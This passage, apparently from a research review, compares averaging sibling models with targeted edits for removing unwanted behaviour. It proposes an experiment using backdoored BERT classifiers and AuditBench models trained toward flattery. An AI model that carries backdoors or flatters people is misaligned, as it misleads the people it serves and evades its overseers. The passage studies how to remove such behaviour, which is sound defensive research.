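Yang and colleagues' test with added clean siblings is probably the closest to a direct comparison, because it measures an unwanted behaviour and starts from the same siblings in both arms. But the method learns the merging proportions as well as the masks, and the ablation covers only the six-sibling merges. Even in those merges, the masks come from the merged model's responses to altered images, not from differences between siblings. DeVec did compare fine-tunes and measure toxicity, but it was tested against subtracting the whole task vector, not against averaging.

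The missing experiment could use existing models. The backdoored BERT siblings from *Here's a Free Lunch* would work for classifiers, and AuditBench has siblings with less mechanical habits, such as flattery. For a fair comparison, the average should include every available sibling, since averaging six worked much better than averaging two. The targeted edit should be set to a strength that lowers accuracy as much as averaging does, because a stronger edit removes more of almost anything. A third arm with an edit of the same size in random directions would show whether the edit's location matters, and a repeat with other training seeds would show whether the result depends on one set of siblings.

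Plain averaging weakens the skills that only the faulty sibling has, while a precise edit would leave them untouched, so a comparison of the two methods would have to measure those skills. Tests in which all the siblings learned the same task can't detect this advantage of selective merging.
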